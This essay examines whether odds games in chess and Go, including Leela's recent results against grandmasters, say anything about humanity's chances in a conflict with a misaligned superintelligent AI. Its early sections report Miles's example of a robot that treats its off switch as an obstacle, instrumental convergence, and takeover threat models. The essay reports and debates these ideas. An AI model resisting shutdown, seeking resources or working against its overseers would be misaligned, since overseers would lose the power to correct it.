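# Whether results from handicap games transfer to a contest between AI and humanity

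## What are handicap games supposed to show about AI?

In a handicap game, the stronger player starts at an agreed disadvantage so that the weaker player has a real chance of winning. Chess and Go players have used handicaps for centuries. Recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have treated handicap games as evidence about a possible conflict between humanity and an AI far more intelligent than any person. They reason that a large enough head start can overcome superior skill on the board, and that humanity would begin such a conflict with nearly all of the world's money, factories, weapons and computers. Critics answer that board games are too unlike the real world for the result to apply.

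### Odds, stones and piece values

Chess players call a handicap "odds". Usually the stronger player removes one or more of their own pieces before the first move, so a player who gives queen odds starts without a queen. The weaker player may instead get extra opening moves, or the stronger player may get less time on the clock. Odds games were most common in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when masters played amateurs for money and had to give them a reasonable chance of winning. Players even graded one another by handicap, so a "rook player" was someone who needed an extra rook against a master.

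In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and puts extra stones on the board, usually between two and nine, before White's first move. Among amateurs, a difference of one rank corresponds to roughly one extra stone.

Chess players conventionally measure a material lead in points. A pawn counts 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The king has no point value, because losing it ends the game. A full set adds up to 39 points. A player without a queen has 30, so the opponent starts with 30 per cent more material.

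That proportion grows as pieces leave the board. If the two sides exchange all their knights and bishops, the totals fall to 27 and 18, and the lead rises to 50 per cent. The player who is ahead therefore gains from every equal trade. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal relied on this in a series of odds games against a computer, avoiding gross mistakes and trading whenever possible.

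The scale is only a rule of thumb. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has studied odds play for decades, considers the standard values right for the endgame but misleading for the starting position, where he values a missing rook at a little over four pawns and a missing knight at about three. A rook starts the game shut in a corner and usually becomes active late, so an extra one can be of little use for many moves.

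### Ratings and the break-even handicap

The best chess engines, which are programs that play chess, have been stronger than the best people for about two decades. The gap is now very wide, as measured by Elo rating, a number that rises and falls with a player's results. When titotal wrote, the top human player, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2853, and the engine Stockfish 14 was rated an estimated 3549. A typical master is rated about 2200, and titotal's own rating, converted from online play, was around 1100.

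The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. For player A against player B the formula is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two players' ratings. A player 400 points behind has an expected score of 1 in 11. Smaller gaps matter less than newcomers tend to think. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a parable by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a club player boasts of a 40 per cent chance against an International Master rated 2400, and a neighbour points out that this would require a rating of 2330. The neighbour also explains why a single number works. If one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will usually beat the third, so players can be placed along a line.

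Stockfish's rating of 3549 is 2449 points above titotal's 1100. Dividing by 400 gives about 6.12, and 10 to that power is about 1.3 million, so titotal's expected score is about 1 in 1.3 million. The formula is crude for gaps this large, as titotal says, and the true chance is probably even lower, about the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

All of this assumes an even start. A handicap changes the result without changing either player's skill, and the handicap at which each side scores 50 per cent is their break-even handicap. It can be used to measure material in rating points. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, reports from long experience that at a rating of about 2400 he breaks even at knight odds against students rated about 1800, so a knight is worth about 600 points at that level. With equal pieces, the formula gives such a student an expected score of 3 per cent.

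How many rating points an extra knight is worth depends heavily on the skill of the player who receives it. Kaufman puts it at around a thousand points when the weaker player is about as good as an International Master, and at perhaps 50 when the weaker player is an average eight-year-old. A head start helps weak players less because they give pieces away so often that one extra piece seldom decides the game. As a child, titotal lost many games at queen odds to a father who played in local tournaments.

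### The claim under attack

titotal's target was a comparison by Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. Miles had likened humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can act across as wide a range of problems as people can, to an amateur playing a grandmaster. In titotal's account, Miles thought it pointless to go into the details of the fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

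In Clearer Thinking's 2021 interview *AI Safety and Solutions*, Miles is also reluctant to describe what a dangerous AI would do, because any plan a person can name is probably not the best plan available to it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use chess to make a similar point in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an ordinary player cannot predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that Stockfish will win.

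An AI could come into conflict with people without anyone intending it if it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what people want from it. In the 2021 interview, Miles gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch a cup of tea. Its designers never mentioned the vase in its way, so the robot will knock it over. Someone then rushes to press the off switch. The robot can't fetch tea if it is switched off, so the switch becomes another obstacle. A more capable robot might avoid the vase while someone can still switch it off, and smash it later.

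Miles admits that the tea example is silly, but the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. A system can achieve its goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps that goal unchanged and acquires more resources. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, and it puts the system at odds with anyone who wants to correct it.

Miles also explains why nobody needs to worry about this with a program that only plays Go. Such a program will beat any human at Go, but it cannot take into account that someone might pull its plug, because that is not a move in Go, whereas a system that acts in the world at large can.

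A second reason to expect trouble is that developers today shape an AI's goals through training rather than writing them line by line. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, summarises Yudkowsky and Soares's view that training a system to behave well could still leave it with strange goals that surface only in new circumstances. In Liron Shapira's *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator* (2025), Miles guessed that an AI might come to care about things that went along with high scores in training, just as people, whom evolution selected for reproduction, came to care about many things that merely went along with it.

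In the same conversation, Miles argued that the gap in ability could be very wide. He reasoned that culture changes far faster than genes, so a species would build a technological civilisation almost as soon as it was clever enough. This suggests that humans sit near the bottom of the range of intelligence that can manage it. Miles concluded that if very capable systems have a goal, they will probably achieve it. By Lawfare's account, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

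Handicap games are used to argue about whether a far more intelligent AI would necessarily win a conflict with humanity. The argument assumes that the conflict has already broken out, so it doesn't address the dispute over how likely misalignment is.

### The handicap argument

titotal's answer begins from the fact that an amateur can beat Stockfish after all, given an extra queen. Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

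1. From an even start, an amateur has practically no chance against a top chess engine.
2. With a large enough lead in material, the same amateur regularly beats the same engine.
3. A lead in resources can therefore outweigh a lead in skill, and some leads are too large for any intelligence to overcome.
4. If people discover a hostile AI early, humanity will have a very large lead in resources over it.
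5. Humanity's lead will be one of those that no AI it actually faces could overcome.
6. So humanity could defeat an AI far more intelligent than any person.

As evidence for premise 2, titotal had won nine of ten games at queen odds, though engines built specially for odds play have since proved much harder to beat. Premise 4 depends on the world's armed forces standing together early in a conflict, while the AI still relies on people for its electricity and servers.

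An earlier essay on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reached premise 3 by calculation. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that beat Stockfish in 2017 after less than a day of training. The essay puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and, following Kaufman, the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. On these figures, AlphaZero without its queen should have an effective rating of about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it reliably.

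Nobody had played those games, and the calculation is rough. It subtracts 2000 rating points for the queen, which at 200 points a pawn makes the queen worth ten pawns. Using the usual value of nine would leave AlphaZero at 1700, and the grandmaster's expected score would still be 99 per cent. The assumption that a pawn is always worth 200 points is weaker, since in Kaufman's own experience the rating value of a handicap depends on the strength of the player who receives it. That value should be higher for a grandmaster than for most people, which if anything helps the essay's case.

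The essay also argues, without relying on odds games, that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". Even a superintelligence must obey the conservation of energy, and someone has to build the equipment that draws its power from the sun, the Earth or the Moon. AlphaZero, though far stronger than any human player, lost 24 of its 1,200 games against Stockfish and mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years.

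### Existence and location

Premises 3 and 5 require very different evidence. Premise 3 includes the claim that some resource lead is too large for any intelligence to overcome. Premise 5 is the claim that humanity's actual lead over a hostile AI is that large.

Games support the existence claim directly, though the rules of chess prove it more firmly than titotal's ten games do. Stockfish is a single opponent of limited skill, so a win against it doesn't show that a better player would have lost with the same pieces. Under the rules, however, a lone king cannot deliver checkmate, so a player reduced to a king cannot win, however clever. An opponent who still has a queen and knows a technique that beginners learn early will force mate every time.

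The point extends to less extreme positions. Chess is a finite game in which both players see the whole board, and a theorem usually credited to Ernst Zermelo shows that every position in such a game is either a forced win for one side or a draw with best play. In a forced win, the side that is ahead has a winning reply to every move, so if it plays correctly, the opponent's intelligence makes no difference. But it still has to find those replies, which is why the eight-year-old gains so little from an extra knight, and why a player may lose a position that is won in theory.

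Outside games, it is hard to deny that some advantages are large enough to beat greater intelligence. A program has few options if it runs on a single unconnected machine and its owner is about to cut the power. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared as *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, thought it so obvious that a large enough advantage beats intelligence that an experiment could add nothing.

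Handicap games show that superior skill alone does not guarantee victory. A prediction based only on the difference in skill leaves out the starting position. The prediction that Stockfish will beat an ordinary player is safe because everyone assumes that both sides start with a full set of pieces. Likewise, anyone who says that humanity would beat AI has to say how large humanity's lead is and how large a lead it would need.

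Games can help with the location claim only if the comparison between the board and the world holds. Chess players can count the material on each side, look up both ratings, and play a few hundred games to find the break-even handicap. But nobody has a rating for humanity or a future AI, or an agreed point value for a power station or an army, and nobody could repeat the contest between AI and humanity.

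titotal concedes this openly: the games reveal "very little about what the equivalent of a 'queen advantage' would be" against a real AGI. Outnumbering the AI's side by 30 per cent would certainly not be enough, since human generals have won battles against much larger armies. The concession goes further: secret information, new technology, betrayal and a much wider choice of strategies would all favour the more intelligent side. titotal sets against this the sheer size of the lead that humanity might have if it caught the AI early, and ends with a modest conclusion, that the victory of brains over brawn is not "obvious". That conclusion needs only the existence claim. The hopeful conclusion in line 6 needs the location claim as well, and to support it with evidence from games, a contest with an AI would have to resemble a handicap game in six respects:

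- Humanity's resources would have to stay under its control and remain usable, as a queen belongs to one player until the other captures it.
- Both sides would have to know the rules and the possible moves, so that the AI could not win by a method that people had never thought of.
- The fight would have to start while the lead was still in place, as a chess game starts with the handicap already on the board.
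- It would also have to end before the AI's better decisions, each worth a little, had used the lead up.
- Billions of people and some two hundred governments would have to act enough like one player for their separate resources to count as a single lead.
- Victory would have to require much the same of each side, as it does in chess, where both players are trying to checkmate a king.

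## How large a handicap can superhuman programs overcome?

By late 2025, the best program for odds chess could give a rook to an International Master (IM) in a slow game and expect a roughly even score. In fast games it could give a rook to almost anyone in the world. Five years earlier, a grandmaster (GM) given only an extra knight had easily beaten one of the strongest engines. The size of the change depends heavily on how long the human has to think.

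Chess players write time limits as two numbers. In a 3+2 game, each side starts with three minutes and gains two seconds with every move. Bullet games give each player a minute or two, blitz games three to five minutes, rapid games ten minutes to about half an hour, and classical games an hour or more.

### Engines built for ordinary chess

In April 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, the 2019 computer world champion, which started every game without a knight. Each side had 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move. Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that about three quarters of the predictions before the match favoured the computer, including some by grandmasters. Smerdon blundered in the opening of the first game and lost it, then won the other five. He traded pieces at the right moments and won the endgames, one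 of them after more than a hundred moves. Kaufman, one of Komodo's developers, concluded that a full knight was too much to give a grandmaster at that speed.

A later version, Komodo Dragon, came closer. According to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), it won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters, scoring a third of the points.

titotal's games against Stockfish in 2023 tested larger handicaps with a much weaker human. Besides the nine wins in ten at queen odds, titotal won two games out of four when Stockfish was missing two bishops. When it was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and needed about 30 more to win one, a win rate of around 2 per cent. At knight odds titotal lost every time.

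Four games are very few, but Kaufman's values for the starting position explain the fall from 50 per cent to 2 per cent better than the conventional scale, which counts two bishops as 6 points and a rook as 5. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, he values a missing bishop at 3.5 and a missing queen at 8, counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1. Two bishops are then worth 7 and a rook about 4. In titotal's games, Stockfish usually won back most of the deficit before the extra rook came into play.

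titotal's Stockfish was also not at full strength. The top setting on Lichess, a free chess site, limits the engine to about a second per move and a search depth of 22. A longer search made no difference at queen odds, where titotal still won easily.

### Leela at knight odds

Volunteers develop Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a chess engine built around a neural network. Around the start of 2024 they began running versions on Lichess that gave odds to anyone who challenged them. At first these versions used an ordinary Leela network with adjusted settings. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated from about 200 rapid games that the knight-odds version performed like a player rated 2630 by FIDE, the international chess federation. In bullet games, that version had won 178, drawn two and lost none.

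The grandmaster David Navara beat this version in March 2024, with six wins, two losses and two draws. The volunteers then trained networks specifically for odds games, using opponents that imitate human play. Marcogio9 reports that one of the new networks played 18 unofficial games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman that autumn, winning 14, drawing two and losing two. The handicap and the time limit were the same as in Smerdon's match with Komodo.

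In December 2024 the grandmaster Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, won one game of 14, drew seven and lost six. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives separate scores for the 3+2 games in both matches, which allow a fairly clean comparison of the old network with the new one. Navara scored 75 per cent in six games at that speed, and Liang scored 20 per cent in ten. By the Elo formula, the difference is about 430 rating points in nine months, though 16 games are too few to give a precise figure.

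A slower match went better for the human. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, played eight games at 60+30. He won the first two, lost one and drew five, according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. The Leela team increased the program's search after the first day, so Benjamin faced a stronger opponent in the last five games. In the same thread, Kaufman reports that after the increase the program scored 8.5 out of 9 in blitz against Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players. It scored 137.5 to 2.5 against opponents rated 2600 to 2800 on Lichess.

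### Nakamura's three matches

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest blitz players, played three of the Leela bots in 2025, starting in March with one-minute games at queen odds. According to Kaufman's account in Restrepo's forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025), Nakamura split the first four games, then gave himself White for a tiebreaker and won it. Kaufman still counts the match as drawn because the team had trained the network to play only White, and the score was 1–1 in the two games where it did.

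In May Nakamura planned to play three 3+2 games against LeelaKnightOdds at knight odds, but ended up playing 16. He won the first, drew two and lost 13, so the program won 14–2. This was still a better result than his peers had managed. Players in the world's top 50 had scored 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version, without a win, according to Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. Kaufman thinks Nakamura resigned some games too early because, once he was far behind, he cared only about winning a second game.

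Nakamura still expected to win comfortably with an extra rook. At the end of June he lost that match too, by 9.5 to 4.5, with two wins, five draws and seven losses. He had White in eight of the 14 games, which made the handicap slightly larger. His score rose from 12.5 per cent with a knight to 32 per cent with a rook. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, infers that a rook is not a much bigger handicap than a knight. Leela was running on a faster graphics card by then, but Kaufman thinks this helped only modestly.

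### A rook in slow chess

An event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 provides evidence from slower games for readers who doubt that blitz is a good test. Nineteen players met at a club and played 38 games against Leela at 90+30, 31 of them at rook odds. Wins and draws earned prize money, and playing in a club ruled out computer help. Kaufman ran most of the games on a single home machine, with Leela moving at blitz speed and playing up to 12 opponents at once.

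At rook odds, Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, scoring 22 points from 31 games (71 per cent). The Elo formula converts that score into a rating advantage of 155 points. The opponents' ratings averaged 2166, so Leela performed like a player rated 2321, just above the 2300 at which FIDE awards its third-highest title, FIDE Master.

Leela did better still against titled players, winning nine of 17 games, drawing five and losing three, for a performance rating of 2417. According to Leela Chess Zero, the program often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening has gone badly for it. Weaker players took the draw, while stronger ones played on and frequently lost.

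The losers usually overlooked something in a complicated position, often when short of time, and seldom made an obvious blunder. Leela's deficit shrank until one serious error made the game close. Players with an extra rook had to play almost perfectly to win. None won with less than 97 per cent on Lichess's accuracy measure, which compares a player's moves with an engine's, and some lost with 90 to 92.

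Kaufman estimates from these games that an IM rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds in classical chess. His estimate is a little above the measured 2321, partly because 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and the official ratings of improving young players tend to lag behind their strength. He estimates about 2600 for knight odds, but on thinner evidence. Leela won both knight-odds games in Jerusalem, one of them against the highest-rated player there, but its score against Benjamin ten months earlier works out at only about 2430. The team had improved Leela's search considerably between the Benjamin games and Jerusalem.

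Leela played five games at two-knight odds, winning one, losing one and drawing three. One of the draws followed a computer crash. Leela's performance rating was only 1743, but three of the games were against underrated 12- and 13-year-olds, and Kaufman suspects that the true break-even rating is closer to 2000.

### A queen for a knight, and a whole queen

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela started without its queen and the human without one knight. This is a handicap of 6 points on the conventional scale and 5 on Kaufman's. Entrants had to identify themselves, hold a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 and finish within 16 hours.

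At 3+0 the program took more than 86 per cent of the points in its first 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman added a second per move. Grandmasters and IMs then played more than 400 games at 3+1 before anyone finished ahead of it. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating over 2700, won 20–14 after a losing first day. The next best, IM Felix Xie, lost 32–25. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) puts the program's performance at about 2600 on the FIDE scale. Players needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it and often failed to win endgames in which they were still a piece ahead.

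A second challenge opened on 21 March, with Leela missing both knights and the time limit back at 3+0. The prize would go to the first player to have at least ten wins and more wins than losses overall. Kaufman expected that winning it would require a rating over 2700. IM Kacper Drozdowski, who had failed at queen for knight, had already beaten the two-knight version convincingly in test games at 3+1.

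Results are less consistent when the human has an extra queen. In March 2025 the IM and chess streamer Levy Rozman beat LeelaQueenOdds 3–2 at 5+3. Around the same time, a Russian grandmaster rated 2400 lost to it 14.5–0.5 at 3+2, a result Kaufman called absurd. Another player in Restrepo's thread, with a self-estimated bullet rating of 2200 to 2300, used an extra queen to beat Lichess's Stockfish 10–0 in one-minute games, then lost four games and drew one against LeelaQueenOdds with five minutes on the clock. So titotal's nine wins in ten are a poor guide to how well a specialised program can play without its queen.

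In April 2025 Kaufman estimated that a player would need a rating of about 2350 to break even at queen odds in ordinary blitz, about 2550 at 1+1, and roughly Nakamura's level at 1+0. He had less evidence for rapid games and guessed 2150 to 2200. According to Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a new network that December added about 50 points in tests against other programs.

The table gives his estimates of the FIDE rating at which a human would score 50 per cent. His estimates for 5+3 games and for queen odds date from spring 2025, so they are probably somewhat low for later versions. A dash means there is no estimate.

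| Handicap | Value in pawns (Kaufman) | Blitz | Rapid | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 2900 (5+3) | near Nakamura's level (10+5) | 2600 |
| Rook | 4 | 2900 (3+2), 2750 (5+3) | – | 2400 |
| Queen for knight | 5 | 2600 (3+1) | – | – |
| Two knights | 6 | – | – | 2000 |
| Queen | 8 | 2350 (3+2) | 2150 (10+5) | – |

### Why thinking time matters so much

The Leela bots limit how many positions they search and move quickly whatever the time limit, so almost all the extra thinking time in a longer game goes to the human. That would help in any chess game, but it helps more at odds, because the player with the extra material only needs to avoid mistakes, and most people make fewer mistakes when they have time to check. The Leela Chess Zero project pointed out that anyone who can win at some handicap in a slow game must therefore have a "fair time control", a speed at which the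 match would be even.

For rook odds, Kaufman compared the Jerusalem games with 59 blitz games, mostly at 3+2, against members of the world's top 50. Leela won 39 of the blitz games, drew 11 and lost nine, for a performance rating of 2909. Its performance rating in Jerusalem was 2321, so the human's extra time was worth about 600 points, compared with the usual estimate of about 500 for ordinary chess.

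Some of that gap may come from the opponents' strength rather than the time control. The blitz opponents' ratings averaged 2714 and the classical opponents' 2166, and Leela tends to perform better against stronger players. If we compare the blitz figure with the 2417 Leela achieved against titled players in Jerusalem, the gap falls to about 490 points, which is still bigger than the difference between a FIDE Master and the world champion at the same time control.

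Nakamura's knight-odds match allows a rough check on a single player. He lost 14–2, which corresponds to a deficit of 338 rating points. Kaufman had suggested that the match would be about even at 10+5, but a forum member objected that nobody gains 338 points by going from 3+2 to 10+5. Kaufman agreed that tripling the time was worth about 200 points. He added that without the early resignations the score might have been 13–3, a deficit of about 255 points, so a 10+5 match would at least be close.

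In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected to the fast games because it is too easy to make blind errors in bullet and blitz, and asked for games of half an hour or an hour. Kaufman (2026) replied that titled players are hard to recruit for long games with small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. He also argued that a strong grandmaster at 3+1 plays about as well as a typical 2200 player at 30+10. He accepted that any rating the bots earn at 3+1 would be several hundred points lower in slow chess.

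### Why a stronger player gets more from the same handicap

Kaufman estimates that in games between people, an extra knight is worth fewer rating points as the players get weaker and blunder more. A player rated 1800 can probably give a knight to one rated 1400, a 1400 to an 1100, and an 1100 to a 900, so the knight's value falls from 400 points to 300 and then 200.

The Leela results fit the top of this scale. If a leading engine is rated about 3550, as Stockfish was in titotal's essay, then knight odds that let a 2600 player break even are worth about 950 points. Kaufman had earlier put the value at about 1,000 points when the player receiving the odds is of International Master strength.

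titotal's results seem to point the other way. By titotal's own conversion, an extra rook made an 1100 player perform like a 2750, and two bishops raised that to 3549. The rook would then be worth 1650 points to a casual player, much more than Kaufman's estimates imply for an IM. The formula is unreliable over such distances, and Stockfish was not at full strength. But the larger reason is probably that Kaufman's human givers knew whom they were playing. titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds, by choosing traps that an amateur would fall into. The rating value of a handicap therefore depends on both players, including how well the stronger one plays from behind.

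With a large enough material advantage, even a beginner can beat a superhuman program. LeelaPieceOdds, the version of Leela that gives two or more pieces, has played more than 100,000 games on Lichess. One opponent, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in their life, beat it after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Once a few pieces were off the board, Leela had so few possible moves that the beginner could check each one.

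### What the online games can and cannot measure

The five main Leela bots passed a million games in December 2025, about 698,000 of them at queen odds. The size of the sample doesn't remove its biases. Most of the published analysis also comes from people who build or run the bots.

Several things make the program look stronger than it is. Most games are fast, and many people play casually, move too quickly or resign too soon. This kind of chess is also unfamiliar to them, and they improve with practice. Xiong credited his success partly to the many one-minute games he had played at queen odds. One FIDE Master rated 2340 won nine games in a row at queen odds at 2+3, while the higher-rated Russian grandmaster managed only one draw in 15.

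Other factors also hurt Leela's results. Some opponents may be using engines. The queen-odds network was weaker as Black, which the team had not trained it to play. Kaufman, in a later post in Restrepo's thread, cites a survey of 3+2 games in which the break-even Lichess rating was 2767 when Leela had White and 2607 when it had Black. Draws are also easy to get for opponents who want nothing more. Restrepo, whose Lichess rating was about 2080, drew five of 14 blitz games at rook odds and lost the other nine. He got some of the draws by closing the position and shuffling his king back and forth for dozens of moves.

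Converting between Lichess and FIDE ratings adds more error. Lichess ratings run higher, by about 170 points in the team's early rapid estimate and by about 300 in Kaufman's later blitz figures. LeelaPieceOdds has faced few strong opponents at some handicaps, and a single user can dominate the sample. One person played more than a thousand games at odds of a queen and two rooks.

### Two stones in Go

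There is much less evidence from Go, where top professionals seldom take a handicap. In January 2018 Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap against Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, and resigned after 77 moves. In December 2019 Lee Sedol, who had lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, ended his career with three games against HanDol, a South Korean program. He won the first with a two-stone handicap, lost the second without a handicap, and lost the third with two stones again.

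Humans won one of these three games at two stones, but three games are too few to find a break-even handicap. They do show that by 2018 a program could sometimes beat the best human players while giving them two stones, a small handicap by amateur standards.

### What moved and what did not

For a strong grandmaster in blitz, the break-even handicap against Leela was less than a knight in March 2024, when Navara won. Two years later it was about a queen for a knight. The handicap therefore rose from below 3 pawns to about 5 on Kaufman's scale, and from below 3 to 6 on the conventional scale. In early 2024, the team estimated Leela's rating at queen odds in rapid chess as 1800 on the generous Lichess scale. A year later, Kaufman estimated it as at least 2150 on FIDE's scale. He admits that the program has exceeded what he and most other experts had thought possible.

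In December 2025 the team was still using a year-old network for rook odds, and recent gains there had come from better search. Kaufman expects the odds bots to keep improving faster than engines do at ordinary chess. But a program that starts without its queen is almost certainly lost against correct play, so it still depends on its opponent making mistakes. Strong players with enough time can usually play correctly. Kaufman, at 78, generally loses to LeelaQueenOdds in blitz but beats it in rapid games.

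## How does the stronger player recover from a lost position?

An engine playing without its queen depends on its opponent's mistakes, so its best move is often the one most likely to cause a mistake. The odds versions of Leela look for such moves, unlike Stockfish, and most of their progress since 2023 has come from getting better at finding them.

### Why Stockfish gives odds badly

Stockfish searches through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on. It scores each line by assuming that both sides will always choose their best move. Choosing the best move against a perfect opponent is called equilibrium play. This works extremely well in an ordinary game, because a weaker opponent eventually makes mistakes without being provoked and the engine never has to take a risk.

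At queen odds, Stockfish evaluates every line as lost and chooses the one that loses by the least. Suppose a move sets a trap but loses a bishop if the opponent finds the only correct reply. Stockfish scores the move as if the opponent will find that reply, so it rates the move a bishop worse and plays something safer. When checkmate is unavoidable, it picks the line that delays mate the longest, even if a shorter line would be much harder for a human opponent to play.

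The alternative is opponent modelling, which means choosing the move that works best against the mistakes this opponent is likely to make. An article on Lichess, *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, explains the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random, with equal odds for each option, can't be exploited but gains nothing from an opponent who always throws rock. Always throwing paper would beat that opponent, but could lose to scissors once the opponent notices.

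### What a trap is worth

Imagine a trap that a perfect opponent always refutes but a certain human falls into 30 per cent of the time. If it works, the engine wins. If it fails, the engine is still losing, as it was before, and can try another. Equilibrium play gives the trap no value at all. Against this human it wins three games in ten, and the chance that at least one of n such traps works is:

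P = 1 − 0.7^n

The human falls into at least one trap in 51 per cent of games with two traps and in 83 per cent of games with five. The human therefore usually loses a game with five traps, despite avoiding each one more often than not.

With a larger handicap, one mistake by the human may not be enough for the engine to recover. If the engine needs two of its five traps to work, its chance falls to 47 per cent, and if it needs three, to 16 per cent. Extra thinking time also helps the human. If it cuts the chance of falling into each trap from 30 per cent to 10, at least one of the five works in only 41 per cent of games. These figures assume that the traps are independent, but real ones aren't. A player who has just escaped one may be more careful afterwards, or may have used up most of the clock.

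Whether the trap is a good idea also depends on the engine's expected score without it. In an even game, a trap that loses when refuted would cut that score from 0.5 to 0.3. In a lost game, the same trap raises it from 0 to 0.3. Avoiding bluffs therefore makes sense for an engine designed for even games, and becomes a weakness only when the engine starts far behind.

### Contempt

The Leela volunteers' first remedy was a setting called contempt, which gives the engine an estimate of how much weaker its opponent is. Leela's neural network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss from each position. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes how the new version adjusted those estimates for the two players' ratings. A complicated position offers the stronger player more chances to win than a quiet one, even though the two may be equally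 balanced when the players are of the same strength. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler's *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* describes the setting as telling Leela that the opponent is rated, say, 400 points lower and asking for openings that give the best winning chances.

The team first suggested a rating gap of 250 points for knight odds. By early 2024, according to Leela Chess Zero, the public knight-odds bot was using 450.

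Contempt changed how Leela judged positions but not which moves its network prioritized, so the setting needed a search of at least 10,000 positions to have its full effect. The setting also worked less well as the handicap grew. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play got rapidly worse with more pieces missing, especially bishops. The network had learned from games with full sets, so it neglected weak squares that the missing bishop would normally have guarded.

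### Networks trained to play from behind

The next step was to train networks on odds games. In a typical training game, a Leela network starts down at least a piece against a second network that imitates human play. The two never swap colours, so the network being trained learns to play odds chess with one colour and to predict human replies for the other.

The imitators came from a separate line of research. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks that predict the move a human will play rather than the best move. Each learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one narrow rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. The best of them predicted nearly 53 per cent of human moves, compared with 33 to 41 per cent for Stockfish and 46 per cent for the best ordinary Leela network. Limiting Stockfish's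 search weakened it but did not make its moves more like those of weak players. Maia was also better than the engines at predicting serious blunders, which an odds-giver most needs to foresee.

In the thread on the bots' millionth game, Kaufman says that the team used between 100,000 and 500,000 generated games for each odds network. Training from nothing would have taken millions of games, but the team started from strong existing networks. Kaufman doesn't mention using the bots' million games against the public for training. The odds networks learned about people mostly from programs that had learned from human games.

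The Leela Chess Zero project found that the new networks needed less search to choose reasonable moves and played better with several pieces missing. But the search still undid some of what the networks had learned.

### Search-contempt

Leela chooses a move by exploring possible continuations one position at a time. Each step of this exploration is called a visit. At every position along the way, it follows the move a with the highest value of:

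Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result found so far after move a, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. P(a) is the probability the network assigned to the move before any search. N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, n(a) is the number of visits to move a, and c is a constant. The second term makes the search try plausible moves with few visits. It matters less as visits add up, and most visits go to the move with the best average result.

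This rule makes sense for Leela's own moves, but standard search applies it to the human's moves too. The longer Leela searches, the better the replies it predicts from the human. A trap that looked promising after a few hundred visits looks useless after 20,000, because by then the search has found the refutation and predicts that the human will play it.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed the rule for the opponent's turns only:

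1. On Leela's own turns, the search works exactly as before.
2. On the opponent's turns, it also works as before until the position has had a set number of visits.
3. The search then freezes the share of visits that each reply has received.
4. From then on it picks the opponent's replies at random in those proportions, however good or bad they turn out to be.

Suppose the limit is 40 visits, and 28 have gone to the reply that refutes a trap and 12 to a natural-looking mistake. Standard search would gradually move nearly all further visits to the refutation, and the value of the trap would fall towards zero. Search-contempt keeps choosing the mistake 30 per cent of the time. Leela can then search much longer for the best way to punish it without making the imagined opponent stronger.

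Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against the same opponent, with these results:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with standard search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

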